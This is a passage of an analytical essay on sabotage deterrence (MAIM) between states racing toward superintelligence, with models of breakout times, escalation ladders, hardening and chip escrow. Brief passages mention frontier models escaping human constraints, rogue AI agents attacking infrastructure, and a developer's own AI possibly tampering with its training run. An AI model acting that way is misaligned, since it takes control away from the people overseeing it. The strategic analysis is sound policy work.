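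The punishment can hurt the slower state too. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more it deters an attack. A war over a breakout would resemble the nuclear case, because the faster state could avoid it by keeping to the limit.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy, with the same risk. This is reasonable when two states are almost level, but much less so when one needs 6 months and the other 18. Tan finds that if monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can stop racing and concentrate on safety. So unequal breakout times could make restraint easier for the faster state.

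The slower state would still be in danger. Tan expects that if a state sees its rival about to win, it will deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defense. A state that is a year behind might have no system to deploy, so sabotage might be its only option. Tan proposes sharing the prize to make losing less terrible. If both states were sure to get equal shares, neither would have a reason to go first.

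### A leader that cannot make its promises believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a case in which the slower state can attack. In the model, the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival doesn't know whether the United States would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The United States first tries to reassure the rival. The rival then either lets the United States finish or starts a preventive war, which harms both sides but always stops the project.

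Reassurance is difficult because an aggressive United States would also want to avoid the war, so it would make the same promises as a peaceful one. Spending money up front to show good intentions doesn't help, since an aggressive government would spend it too. A penalty for breaking the promises helps only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking them. In the earlier illustration, that gain is the difference between *V* and *R*, or 80. Somebody would also have to impose the penalty on a country that had already become dominant.

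Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders change and so do their aims. Patell and Guest show that the rival will hold back only if the chance of a peaceful United States turning aggressive is no higher than

cost of war / cost of being dominated

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being dominated, it should attack when it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20 percent. If it would lose only 5 from carrying out sabotage, that threshold falls to 5 percent. If an attack would lose it 20 and had only a 64 percent chance of success, the threshold would rise to about 31 percent.

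In this model the threat can't deter the United States from building the AI, because the United States has no option to stop. The threat only gives it a reason to offer reassurance, which an aggressive government would offer too. A slower state would therefore do better to aim its threat at the system's construction, which it can still prevent, than at later misuse.

This bleak result depends on the assumption that the United States will certainly gain a decisive strategic advantage unless someone attacks it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure. A rival might doubt that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If each of these conditions had a 50 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. The rival would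 then hold back from a war that harmed it by 20, but would still have reason to attempt sabotage that harmed it by only 5. Uncertainty makes promises of restraint easier to accept and threats of severe attacks less believable.

### A pause that keeps the leader ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. In its model, a leader and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but brings a 15 percent risk, based on expert surveys, that a winner loses control of its AI. The model measures the harm of catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, and the harm can be larger.

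The results depend on the size of the lead. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas imply that two level states will each pause in return for the other's pause as long as a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while the other races, a state would have to consider a catastrophe about nine times as bad as winning is good. Between these two thresholds, each state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

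A sabotage threat could help a lot here, because a state that expects cheating to fail needs less trust. Roussel and colleagues don't include sabotage, but it is easy to add. Suppose the states are level and catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. Racing against a paused rival is then worth 0.57 and pausing is worth 0.50. A 13 percent chance that sabotage would stop the cheater and leave it with nothing would be enough to make pausing the better choice.

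If the leader is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both states pause, it will join a mutual pause without any threat, even if it doesn't care about catastrophe. The laggard is now the one that might cheat, and it will join only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call it "subversion" when the leader pauses and the laggard races.

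The slower state hardly seems to need a threat here because a pause in this model doesn't prevent superintelligence. The states go on competing under maximum safety, and the leader keeps its 88 percent chance of winning. The leader therefore gives up almost nothing by agreeing to pause, and the slower state will probably still lose. If the pause kept the system from being built, restraint would be worth much less to the leader, and the slower state would again need a strong threat.

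## Whether states would carry out the threat, and how it could escalate

A threat of sabotage can deter a breakout only if the faster state expects its rival to carry out the sabotage. The rival has good reason not to, because attacking a nuclear power could start a war that would be worse for the rival than losing the AI race.

### The slower state's choice

Suppose the slower state has just detected a breakout. Let *p* be the chance that the breakout would let its rival dominate it, *D* the loss from being dominated, and *s* the chance that sabotage prevents this. Attacking also brings a risk *r* of a major war, which would cost the slower state *W*. On average, the attack is worthwhile if

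*r* < (*p* × *s* × *D*) / *W*

Suppose *D* is 100, *W* is 500, and *s* is the 64 percent from the worked example. If leaders think domination is 50 percent likely, they should attack only if the risk of war is below 6.4 percent. If they are certain of it, that limit rises to 12.8 percent.

Quiet hacking might carry a risk that low, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil almost certainly wouldn't. The faster state can make the same estimate, so it may believe a threat to hack its project but not a threat to bomb it.

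A threat to bomb is also hard to believe because the target would usually be a company's data center, which may serve ordinary customers too. Governments normally justify force as self-defense against an attack that has happened or is about to happen. Training an AI model is not such an attack, so the slower state would have to persuade its allies, and perhaps its own generals, to risk war over a predicted danger.

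The faster state has some historical reason to expect that its rival won't carry out the threat. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Nuclear weapons don't rule out attacks, though. India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's air bases in May 2025, and Ukraine damaged Russian bombers the following month, but these attacks came during open fighting, not because one side feared what the other might build.

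### What could make the threat believable

Fear of domination could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will understand the danger because spying on a rival's AI and preparing to disrupt it are already part of the job for intelligence agencies and military hackers. This is good reason to expect states to prepare attacks, but less reason to expect them to carry them out. For example, as far as is publicly known, China's Volt Typhoon hackers have never used their access to American infrastructure to cause a blackout.

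Gradual steps help because the slower state doesn't have to threaten a war. It only has to threaten to start something that might get out of control, which the economist Thomas Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance." The first step is small enough that a rival can believe the slower state would take it. But this kind of threat works because it is dangerous, so if Hendrycks and Khoja's measures made escalation very safe, they would also make the early steps less frightening.

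Leaders can also commit themselves in public so that backing down would embarrass them, though this doesn't always work. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line, but he did not order strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus a year later. The threat still helped bring about an agreement in which Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons. A red line at intelligence recursion would be even easier to back away from, because a leader who didn't want to attack could say the evidence was unclear.

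### What Stokes wrote and what the press reported

American analysts now openly discuss such attacks, including cases in which the United States is the slower state. The best-known example is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition with China.

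The report's summary makes nine recommendations and does not mention military strikes. One is to hold an exercise on how and at what point Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes other passages from Stokes's report, in which a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal behavior short of war. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes also says that conventional bombs can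 destroy data centers, but calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

At an online event on September 3, 2026, a week after the report came out, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This is sensible advice for a slower state, whose leaders would otherwise have to set the standard of proof during a crisis.

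Press coverage made the report sound much more aggressive. According to Wilkins's headline, Stokes said it was time to consider strikes. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described this as a proposal to carry them out. A week later, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the idea as if it were Stokes's instruction.

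Stokes also thinks that a country that built AGI might sometimes be unable to turn it into wealth and military power. Leaders who agreed would put *p* well below one half, so they would have little reason to risk a war by bombing data centers.

### How the threat looks from China

The Chinese news site Guancha reported on Stokes's ideas in *鲁莽至极* (2026), whose title means "reckless in the extreme." The phrase came from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha describes the data centers as civilian infrastructure and argues that technological competition does not justify declaring war. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not American policy, but objects that discussing strikes in public makes the atmosphere more hostile.

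This was commentary, not an official statement, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. It does suggest how a Chinese audience would receive an American threat. Beijing would also find it awkward to threaten American data centers if it officially took the same position.

Better evidence comes from a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

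The essay weakens one objection to MAIM, that senior Chinese officials would find the danger too outlandish to act on. The danger it describes is losing control of AI, and a government that fears this has a reason to stop an American recursion even if it trusts American intentions. But the same fear could lead it to seek a treaty instead, and an essay in a party journal is weak evidence that the government would decide to attack.

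Other evidence suggests China is less alarmed. Mazarr found earlier in 2026 that most reports on official Chinese thinking agreed that Chinese experts did not see China approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They saw the competition as gradual and thought putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Stokes similarly thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not yet the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. If they are right, China might not be frightened enough to make a believable threat until an American breakout was close.

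### An exchange, step by step

Suppose China is the slower state and begins by secretly corrupting an American training run. The developer may blame its own software, in which case nothing escalates. If it finds signs of tampering, it still has to work out who was responsible, and AI is making this harder. Investigators have often treated a very sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it, but criminals with good AI can now carry out such attacks too. According to CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

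An AI might also be responsible for the sabotage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a mock National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. During a recursion, the developer would have to consider whether its own AI had tampered with the training run.

An unidentified attacker can provoke retaliation against the wrong country, and this risk remains even if sabotage can deter without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. Russia, for instance, might sabotage an American project and hope that Washington blamed China. That would delay the leader and set Russia's two stronger rivals against each other.

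If covert tampering achieves too little, China might use its access to American utilities to cut off a data center's power. The United States would then know it was under attack and would probably respond with its own cyberattacks. But it might not know why, because the same power lines and communications networks serve ports and military bases.

CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an account of a war game by another Washington think tank, describes how the Chinese side attacked West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while railways and aviation kept running. Even three days of disruption can matter when an army is trying to move troops and ammunition. An American commander who saw a blackout spread from a data center to a nearby port might therefore suspect that China was about to invade Taiwan.

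The next step might be physical sabotage by agents with drones or explosives. A burned-out building is much harder to pass off as an accident, and people may have died in it. The public can see the damage, so the American government would face strong pressure to retaliate even before it could prove who was responsible.

A state might not limit its retaliation to AI projects. The Washington Times (2026) reported that during the war of 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned they would strike Stargate, an AI data center in the United Arab Emirates, if the United States bombed Iran's power grid. The United States could do the reverse and answer a Chinese attack on a data center by shutting down part of China's grid, which would harm many people who had nothing to do with AI.

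A missile strike would leave no doubt who was responsible, and the United States would almost certainly retaliate with force. The Modern War Institute warns that a large share of economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen huge data center campuses. Destroying one would then be an attack on the American economy as well as on an AI project.

A Chinese strike on an American AI cluster might also look like an attack on the American military. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, expects data infrastructure to be key to connecting long-range munitions, combat aircraft, space systems and missile defenses (Fortune, 2026). If the strike damaged those connections, American commanders might conclude that China was trying to blind them before a larger attack. They would have to decide quickly, and some of the missiles China might use could also carry nuclear warheads.

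The following table gives each step an invented risk of war. The running total is the chance that a war has started by the end of each step.

| Step | Can the victim tell who did it? | Risk added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tampering | Often not | 1% | 1% |
| Open cyberattack on utilities | Probably, but perhaps not why | 3% | 4% |
| Physical sabotage by agents | Probably, after an investigation | 10% | 14% |
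| Missile strikes | Yes | 30% | 40% |

Leaders who thought domination was 50 percent likely would accept a 6.4 percent risk of war, so they would stop after the open cyberattack. Leaders who were certain of domination would accept a 12.8 percent risk. If these leaders knew in advance that only physical sabotage, the third step, would work, they would not start, because the first three steps together carry a risk of about 14 percent. But if they had already taken the first two steps without starting a war, they would go ahead with the third, because it would add a risk of only 10 percent.

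Gradual escalation can therefore lead a government further than it would have agreed to go at the start. It can also confuse the victim. In the worked example, the slower state has only two months between its first attack and the end of the breakout. If it goes through every stage of escalation in that time, its rival may be under missile attack while still investigating the first failed training run.

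### The RAND critique

Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller object to MAIM mainly because of dangers like this. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, especially with no obvious threshold for an attack. They say each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia," which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

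The point about hundreds of targets is probably overstated. A saboteur who wants a delay of several months can target the few largest clusters, unless the faster state has already dispersed its work. The point about thresholds is more serious, because it applies even to a state with plenty of missiles.

A threat of sabotage can be too weak to deter a breakout but still strong enough to cause a crisis, so the critique doesn't contradict itself by calling the threat both unconvincing and dangerous. Suppose the faster state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will attack. It might go ahead with the breakout anyway, but it would put its forces on alert, and the slower state might mistake the alert for preparations to attack.

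Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward, because it depends on a standing threat to strike first. Mazarr would prefer that states formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and become resilient enough to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI projects and the systems around them more resilient.

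Resilience would make attacks less tempting, but the slower state mainly fears that the leader will succeed, and protecting its own data centers wouldn't prevent that. If the leader became resilient too, the slower state could no longer sabotage it.

### Would announcing a ladder help?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly blame MAIM for a danger that comes from racing to build superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack a threatening project even if no one had named the strategy. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive," but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is what is coercive, and that stopping it is self-defense.

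MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not remove the temptation to attack. But their argument is weaker when states have already agreed to limit AI. If both sides are keeping the agreement and one attacks because of a false alarm, an AI race did not cause the attack. The threat of sabotage would have contributed to the war, although it might also have discouraged real cheating.

Announcing a ladder, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, could make each attack less likely to cause a war, because the victim would recognize a limited attack as limited. But it could also make attacks more common, because governments would come to see them as acceptable. Suppose that without a ladder there is a 20 percent chance of an attack, and that an attack has a 10 percent chance of causing a war. The overall risk of war is then 2 percent. If a ladder cut the chance that an attack causes a war to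 4 percent but raised the chance of an attack above 50 percent, the overall risk would increase.

Hendrycks and Khoja want attacks on bids for superintelligence to become more acceptable. They expect norms to shift as governments grasp the danger, which would make sabotage easier to justify at home and abroad. The same shift would make it easier for a government to justify attacking an ordinary project it had mistaken for a bid for dominance. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

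Publishing an escalation ladder would probably affect hacking and bombing differently. If Stokes is right that governments already partly accept cyberattacks, announcing rules for them would add clarity without making them much more acceptable. But Stokes thinks bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China, and a published ladder with missile strikes near the top would make that threshold seem less important.

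The reaction to Stokes's report also suggests that publishing any ladder of responses is risky. Headlines dropped the report's qualifications within days, and if a government published a carefully limited list, its rival's public might hear only about the bombing. The government could explain the list privately instead. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But a private warning commits a leader less firmly than a public one, so the rival might be less likely to believe it.

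States could also rule out strikes while leaving cyberattacks as an option. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these facilities every year since 1992. A similar agreement on data centers would give the slower state a list of its rival's declared sites, and any large data center missing from the list would look suspicious. In return, the slower state would give up the attacks most likely to cause delays of several months. It could probably accept this only if the gap in breakout times was small enough for the delays from cyberattacks to make up.

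## The leader's incentive to disarm its rival first

A sabotage threat that works gives the faster state a reason to eliminate the threat. In the earlier illustration, a successful breakout is worth 100 to the faster state and restraint is worth 20, but a 64 percent chance of sabotage and a punishment of 60 make attempting a breakout worth less than restraint.

Now suppose the faster state protects its project so well that each attack's chance of success falls from 80 to 40 percent. The chance that two attacks both work is then

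0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

and a breakout is worth about 74, even with the punishment. To deter it, the slower state would have to threaten a punishment above 400, which is four times the value of the breakout itself. It could prepare more attacks instead, but it would need five attempts to have about the same chance of two successes as it used to have with two. The faster state gains about 54 from the protection, so it would pay a great deal for it.

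### The leader's options

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND's Karl Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack on an AI project: make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the attacker something better than attacking.

Better computer security is the least provocative way to make attacks fail, because companies need it anyway to keep out criminals. A leader with better AI than its rival could plausibly halve a hacker's chance of success, though this would do nothing against missiles. Security can still backfire. Mueller notes that instead of attacking, China might prefer to let Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. Security good enough to prevent theft would prevent that, and China might then start planning sabotage.

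Burial and dispersal protect mainly against missiles and bombs. Dispersal could greatly lower an attacker's chances, since the slower state would have to destroy four sites out of five in the earlier example. Burial takes years, leaves some equipment exposed at the surface, and is easy to notice. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to attack any attempt to build a large underground data center. Satellites can monitor that red line, whereas they can't monitor the start of a recursion. But the owner might be digging only to protect itself from attacks like the Iranian drone attacks on Amazon. Dispersal is harder to treat as a red line, because cloud companies already spread out their data centers for commercial reasons.

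Expelling a rival's spies can delay its attack but not prevent it. In the worked example, a two-month delay is enough to ruin the slower state's chances. Small expulsions are routine. When the United States closed China's consulate in Houston in July 2020, accusing it of espionage, China closed the American consulate in Chengdu and the matter went no further. A sudden purge of foreign researchers from AI labs would be much more alarming, especially if the labs also stopped releasing models, because the slower state would have lost the sources that might have reassured it.

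The leader could also disrupt the rival's attack networks. It could start with infected machines in its own country, as the FBI did in late 2023 when it deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon was using to hide its traffic. China could hardly call this aggression, but the hackers later tried to rebuild the network, so the gain may be temporary. Hacking the hackers' own computers might do more damage, but it would be riskier. A Chinese unit that can black out a data center could also disrupt American ports in a war over Taiwan, so China might see an attack on the unit as the start of that war.

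Striking the launchers that threaten a data center is the most extreme option and would probably achieve the least. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI could not make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear force reliable, because an enormous number of things would have to go right in an operation nobody could test beforehand. A strike on conventional missiles would also be unreliable if their owner hides them on submarines or moves them by truck, and it would leave the hackers untouched. It would also be very dangerous, because China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Beijing might think the United States was trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent.

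Once a leader had the dangerous system, it might still be tempted to attack its rival and stop it from catching up, and it could use the new AI to help plan the attack. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves and to deny them to rivals.

The leader could also threaten massive retaliation for attacks instead of trying to make them fail. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article calls this "effective hardening" and describes it as plausible but destabilizing. If the threat halved the chance that the slower state attacked, the overall chance of successful sabotage would fall from 64 to 32 percent. Mueller points out that such threats are hard to make credible against limited or deniable attacks. They therefore deter missile strikes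 better than hacking, and a leader would probably combine them with better security.

### Pressure on the slower state to attack early

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing. Schelling argued that a small advantage to going first can grow into a strong temptation once both sides worry about it.

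Sabotage has this problem because some attacks work only until the target prepares for them. If China saw the United States begin to remove Chinese hackers from American power companies, it would have to use its remaining access or lose it. American officials could foresee this, so they would want to remove all the hackers in one night, without warning. China would then have a reason to attack at the first hint of such an operation.

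Even without any misunderstanding, a state may attack early because it is getting weaker. Fearon argued in 1995 that a declining state may fight a rising one because the rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other.

Hardening can cause such a shift. Suppose the slower state sees its rival start to harden and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will go on to break out and dominate it. As before, the slower state would lose 100 if dominated and 500 in a major war. Suppose also that an attack carries a 4 percent risk of such a war, for an average loss of 20.

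| Slower state's choice | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 20 + 0.5 × 0.36 × 100 | 38 |
| Wait, if the rival stays exposed | 0.5 × (20 + 0.36 × 100) | 28 |
| Wait, if the rival finishes hardening | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |

If the rival stays exposed, the slower state should wait, because it will have to attack only if a breakout begins. Once the rival has finished hardening, an attack has a 16 percent chance of success. It would prevent an average loss of 16 but cause a loss of 20, so the slower state would not attack even during a breakout. If the rival is hardening, the slower state therefore does best to attack now, before it has any evidence of a breakout.

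Powell's analysis suggests that the leader could avoid the attack by giving the slower state something worth at least 12, perhaps a large supply of chips, before finishing its own hardening. A promise to transfer it later would be worth little, because the leader could break it once its defenses were complete.

The example probably exaggerates the case for attacking early. It assumes that an early attack is as likely to work as one during a breakout, but a leader that hadn't started its breakout could replace its chips before doing so. The attack might even convince the leader to start one, as with Iraq after Osirak.

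The slower state's fear of domination may also be exaggerated. In this example, it should attack early only if it thinks domination is at least 31 percent likely. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, partly because a state that faced a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. If the slower state's leaders agreed and put the chance of domination at 10 percent, they would expect to lose 10 by waiting and about 24 by attacking. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, right or wrong.

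### The missile-defense treaty as a model

Under MAIM, states would address this problem through a mutual understanding not to fortify AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defense sites each, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The reasoning was that a state able to stop a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first, so building defenses could look like preparing for war. A leader with invulnerable data centers could likewise break out without fear of sabotage.

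The comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty works well for large construction projects. Missile defenses were expensive and might not have worked, so both sides had something to gain by not building them, and the same may be true of underground data centers. Satellites could also check compliance with much of the treaty. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989. A six-year delay was tolerable for a radar, but an AI breakout might be over in months.

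The comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty works much less well for computer security. Inspectors can count interceptors, but a rival can't see that an engineer has fixed a software flaw. The fix also protects against any attacker, whereas an interceptor stops only missiles. The treaty also bound two countries that were about equally able to destroy each other, while a ban on fortification would hurt the leader in AI more than its rival.

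Hendrycks and Khoja state the rule more loosely, advising states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. This allows routine security but lets the rival decide what counts as drastic, and the slower state has the most reason to be suspicious.

A deeper difference is that the treaty left cities exposed but allowed each side to protect its missiles, in silos and submarines, so neither could disarm the other. An AI data center is like a city in that its owner would hate to lose it, and like a missile in that the rival fears it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave it exposed as cities were, while Mazarr wants to protect it as missiles were, so that no one can hope to get away with attacking it.

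Mazarr's advice makes sense if AI improves gradually, because each side could then safely let the other feel secure. But if a breakout can be decisive, protecting the faster state's data centers also makes its breakout harder to stop.

The treaty's end is also a warning. Either side could leave with six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, since Russia had far more warheads than any planned defense could stop. The treaty expired in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a long-range torpedo, as a response to American missile defenses.

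Russia could take years to respond because it still had its deterrent, but the slower state in AI might lose most of its deterrent as soon as its rival finished hardening against sabotage. Six months' notice would give the slower state time to react, but would also give it a deadline for attacking. In the worked example, six months is as long as the faster state's whole breakout.

### Keeping out terrorists but not superpowers

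George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to defend against weak enemies, and MAIM could fail for the same reason. Under MAIM, developers are supposed to keep terrorists away from model weights but leave their projects open to sabotage by great powers. Many of the measures that would keep out terrorists, such as screening staff and monitoring networks, would also keep out great-power saboteurs.

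In principle, a developer could aim for security that stops terrorists but not Chinese intelligence, which is much more capable. Researchers at RAND have proposed five levels of security for AI models, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Delaney advises people who favor MAIM not to pursue that level. A lower level might be enough to stop terrorists.

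But AI is shrinking this difference in capability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured test network cheaply, and freely available models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that lag holds, terrorists may be able to run similar attacks by the middle of 2027. A developer that wanted to keep them out would then need defenses that also stopped many state attacks, because any weakness it left for Chinese spies would be open to everyone else too.

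A more promising approach is for a developer to guard its model weights as tightly as possible but leave its power lines and cooling equipment exposed. This would help keep the weights from terrorists, who mainly want them, while still letting a saboteur stop the project by shutting down the chips. The developer could also admit inspectors to provide some of the information that spies would otherwise have gathered.

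Tighter security against terrorists would hurt the slower state, which could no longer steal the finished model, corrupt its training or plant a backdoor in it. Its remaining options would be bombs and attacks on utilities, which might last only days or weeks. Any sabotage between states could therefore become more violent.

### Delaney's opposite lists

Delaney gives one set of recommendations for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, and another for people who prefer the race.

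| | If you favor MAIM | If you favor a US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Build them in remote places, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity | Harden them in advance, and invest in training across many sites |
| China's fears | Make China more concerned about a race to superintelligence | Convince China that the US doesn't plan to crush it |
| Use of force | Prepare plans for halting a rival's AI project | Commit to severe retaliation for any attack |

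The middle row matters most for the danger of an early attack. MAIM works only if China is frightened enough to act, while a leader that hardens its projects needs China to stay calm. A government that took half its advice from each list could badly frighten its rival just as the rival was about to lose its chance to attack. This could easily happen by accident, for example if companies improved their security for commercial reasons while politicians talked about dominating the world with AI.

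### Whether a leader can promise restraint

A leader that hardened its projects could try to reassure its rival by promising not to abuse its position. *Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war especially plausible if the leader can't or won't make such a commitment credibly. Patell and Guest's model shows why these promises are hard to believe, but their paper also examines practical ways to make them more credible.

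One way to restrain the leader is to give Congress more control over the use of force. The effect would depend heavily on which operations the law covered. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A disarming attack with AI weapons might involve no troops and be over in hours. Covert action is even harder to restrain, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit advance notice to eight members of Congress. A secret campaign against a rival's attack networks could therefore begin before most of Congress knew about it.

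The United States could also train its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, or build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The rival would therefore need proof that nobody had altered the model and that the United States had no secret models without the safeguard.

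The most interesting idea is to put chips in escrow. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips make better collateral than money because the United States could go on using them, and because losing money might matter little to a country that AI had made very rich. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its rival at the same time.

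Patell and Guest have in mind a promise not to use a decisive advantage against other countries, but escrow could also enforce a promise not to break out. Suppose the faster state in the worked example keeps two-thirds of its chips abroad, and that its speed depends only on how many chips it has. The host cuts off access as soon as the slower state detects the breakout, in month 2. Four months of work remain, and they now take three times as long, so the delay is

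4 × (3 − 1) = 8 months

which is exactly the setback the slower state needs, and nobody has had to attack anything. The host would have to act immediately on the slower state's evidence, and the leader could have no hidden chips at home. Two-thirds is also far more than American companies keep abroad today. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty now.

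A less demanding promise might be enough. Patell and Guest note that restraint may have to last only until the strategic situation changes, for example because the rival catches up. If the faster state in the worked example finished its system without interference, the slower state would finish its own 14 months later. The faster state would have to keep its promise not to use its lead against the slower state only for those 14 months.

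## Sabotage threats alongside or instead of equal compute caps

Compute caps deal with unequal breakout times more directly than promises or threats do, because they can slow the faster state. States could adopt equal caps instead of threatening sabotage, or they could threaten sabotage to enforce the caps.

If the states rely on threats alone, neither has to sign anything or give up any chips. But the slower state must stay able to attack its rival's projects, and the faster state must leave them exposed. Equal caps without threats require more from the faster state, which has to give up much of its lead, and both states have to admit inspectors. If one cheats, the other can only resume its own program. Caps enforced by threats require the most from the faster state, because it both gives up chips and stays exposed to attack.

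### The worked example with caps

With breakout times of 6 and 18 months, the slower state needs two successful attacks, and the chance that both work is 64 percent. Now suppose a cap takes away enough of the faster state's chips to raise its breakout time to 12 months. The slower state was already under the cap, so it still needs 18. Without sabotage, it would finish 8 months after its rival, which is 2 months more than it would tolerate:

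*S* ≥ 2 + 18 − 12 − 6 = 2 months

One successful attack is now enough, and a single attempt has an 80 percent chance. The slower state also has more time. If it can attack every two months from month 4, it gets four attempts before month 12, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.998

At the same pace of attack, the chance without the cap was about 77 percent.

Milder attacks also become useful, because the rival still has eight months of work left in month 4. If it has spread that work over five sites, knocking out one of them for ten months would cause the necessary delay. Without the cap, the slower state would have to knock out four.

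If both states need 12 months, the slower state starts and finishes 2 months late, which it can tolerate without attacking. When breakout times are equal, the cheater's lead equals the detection time, so the slower state could take up to 6 months to notice the breakout.

| Arrangement | Breakout times | Lead without sabotage | Setback needed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats alone | 6 and 18 months | 14 months | 8 months | 64% |
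| Caps enforced by threats | 12 and 18 months | 8 months | 2 months | 80% |
| Equal caps without threats | 12 and 12 months | 2 months | None | No attack needed |

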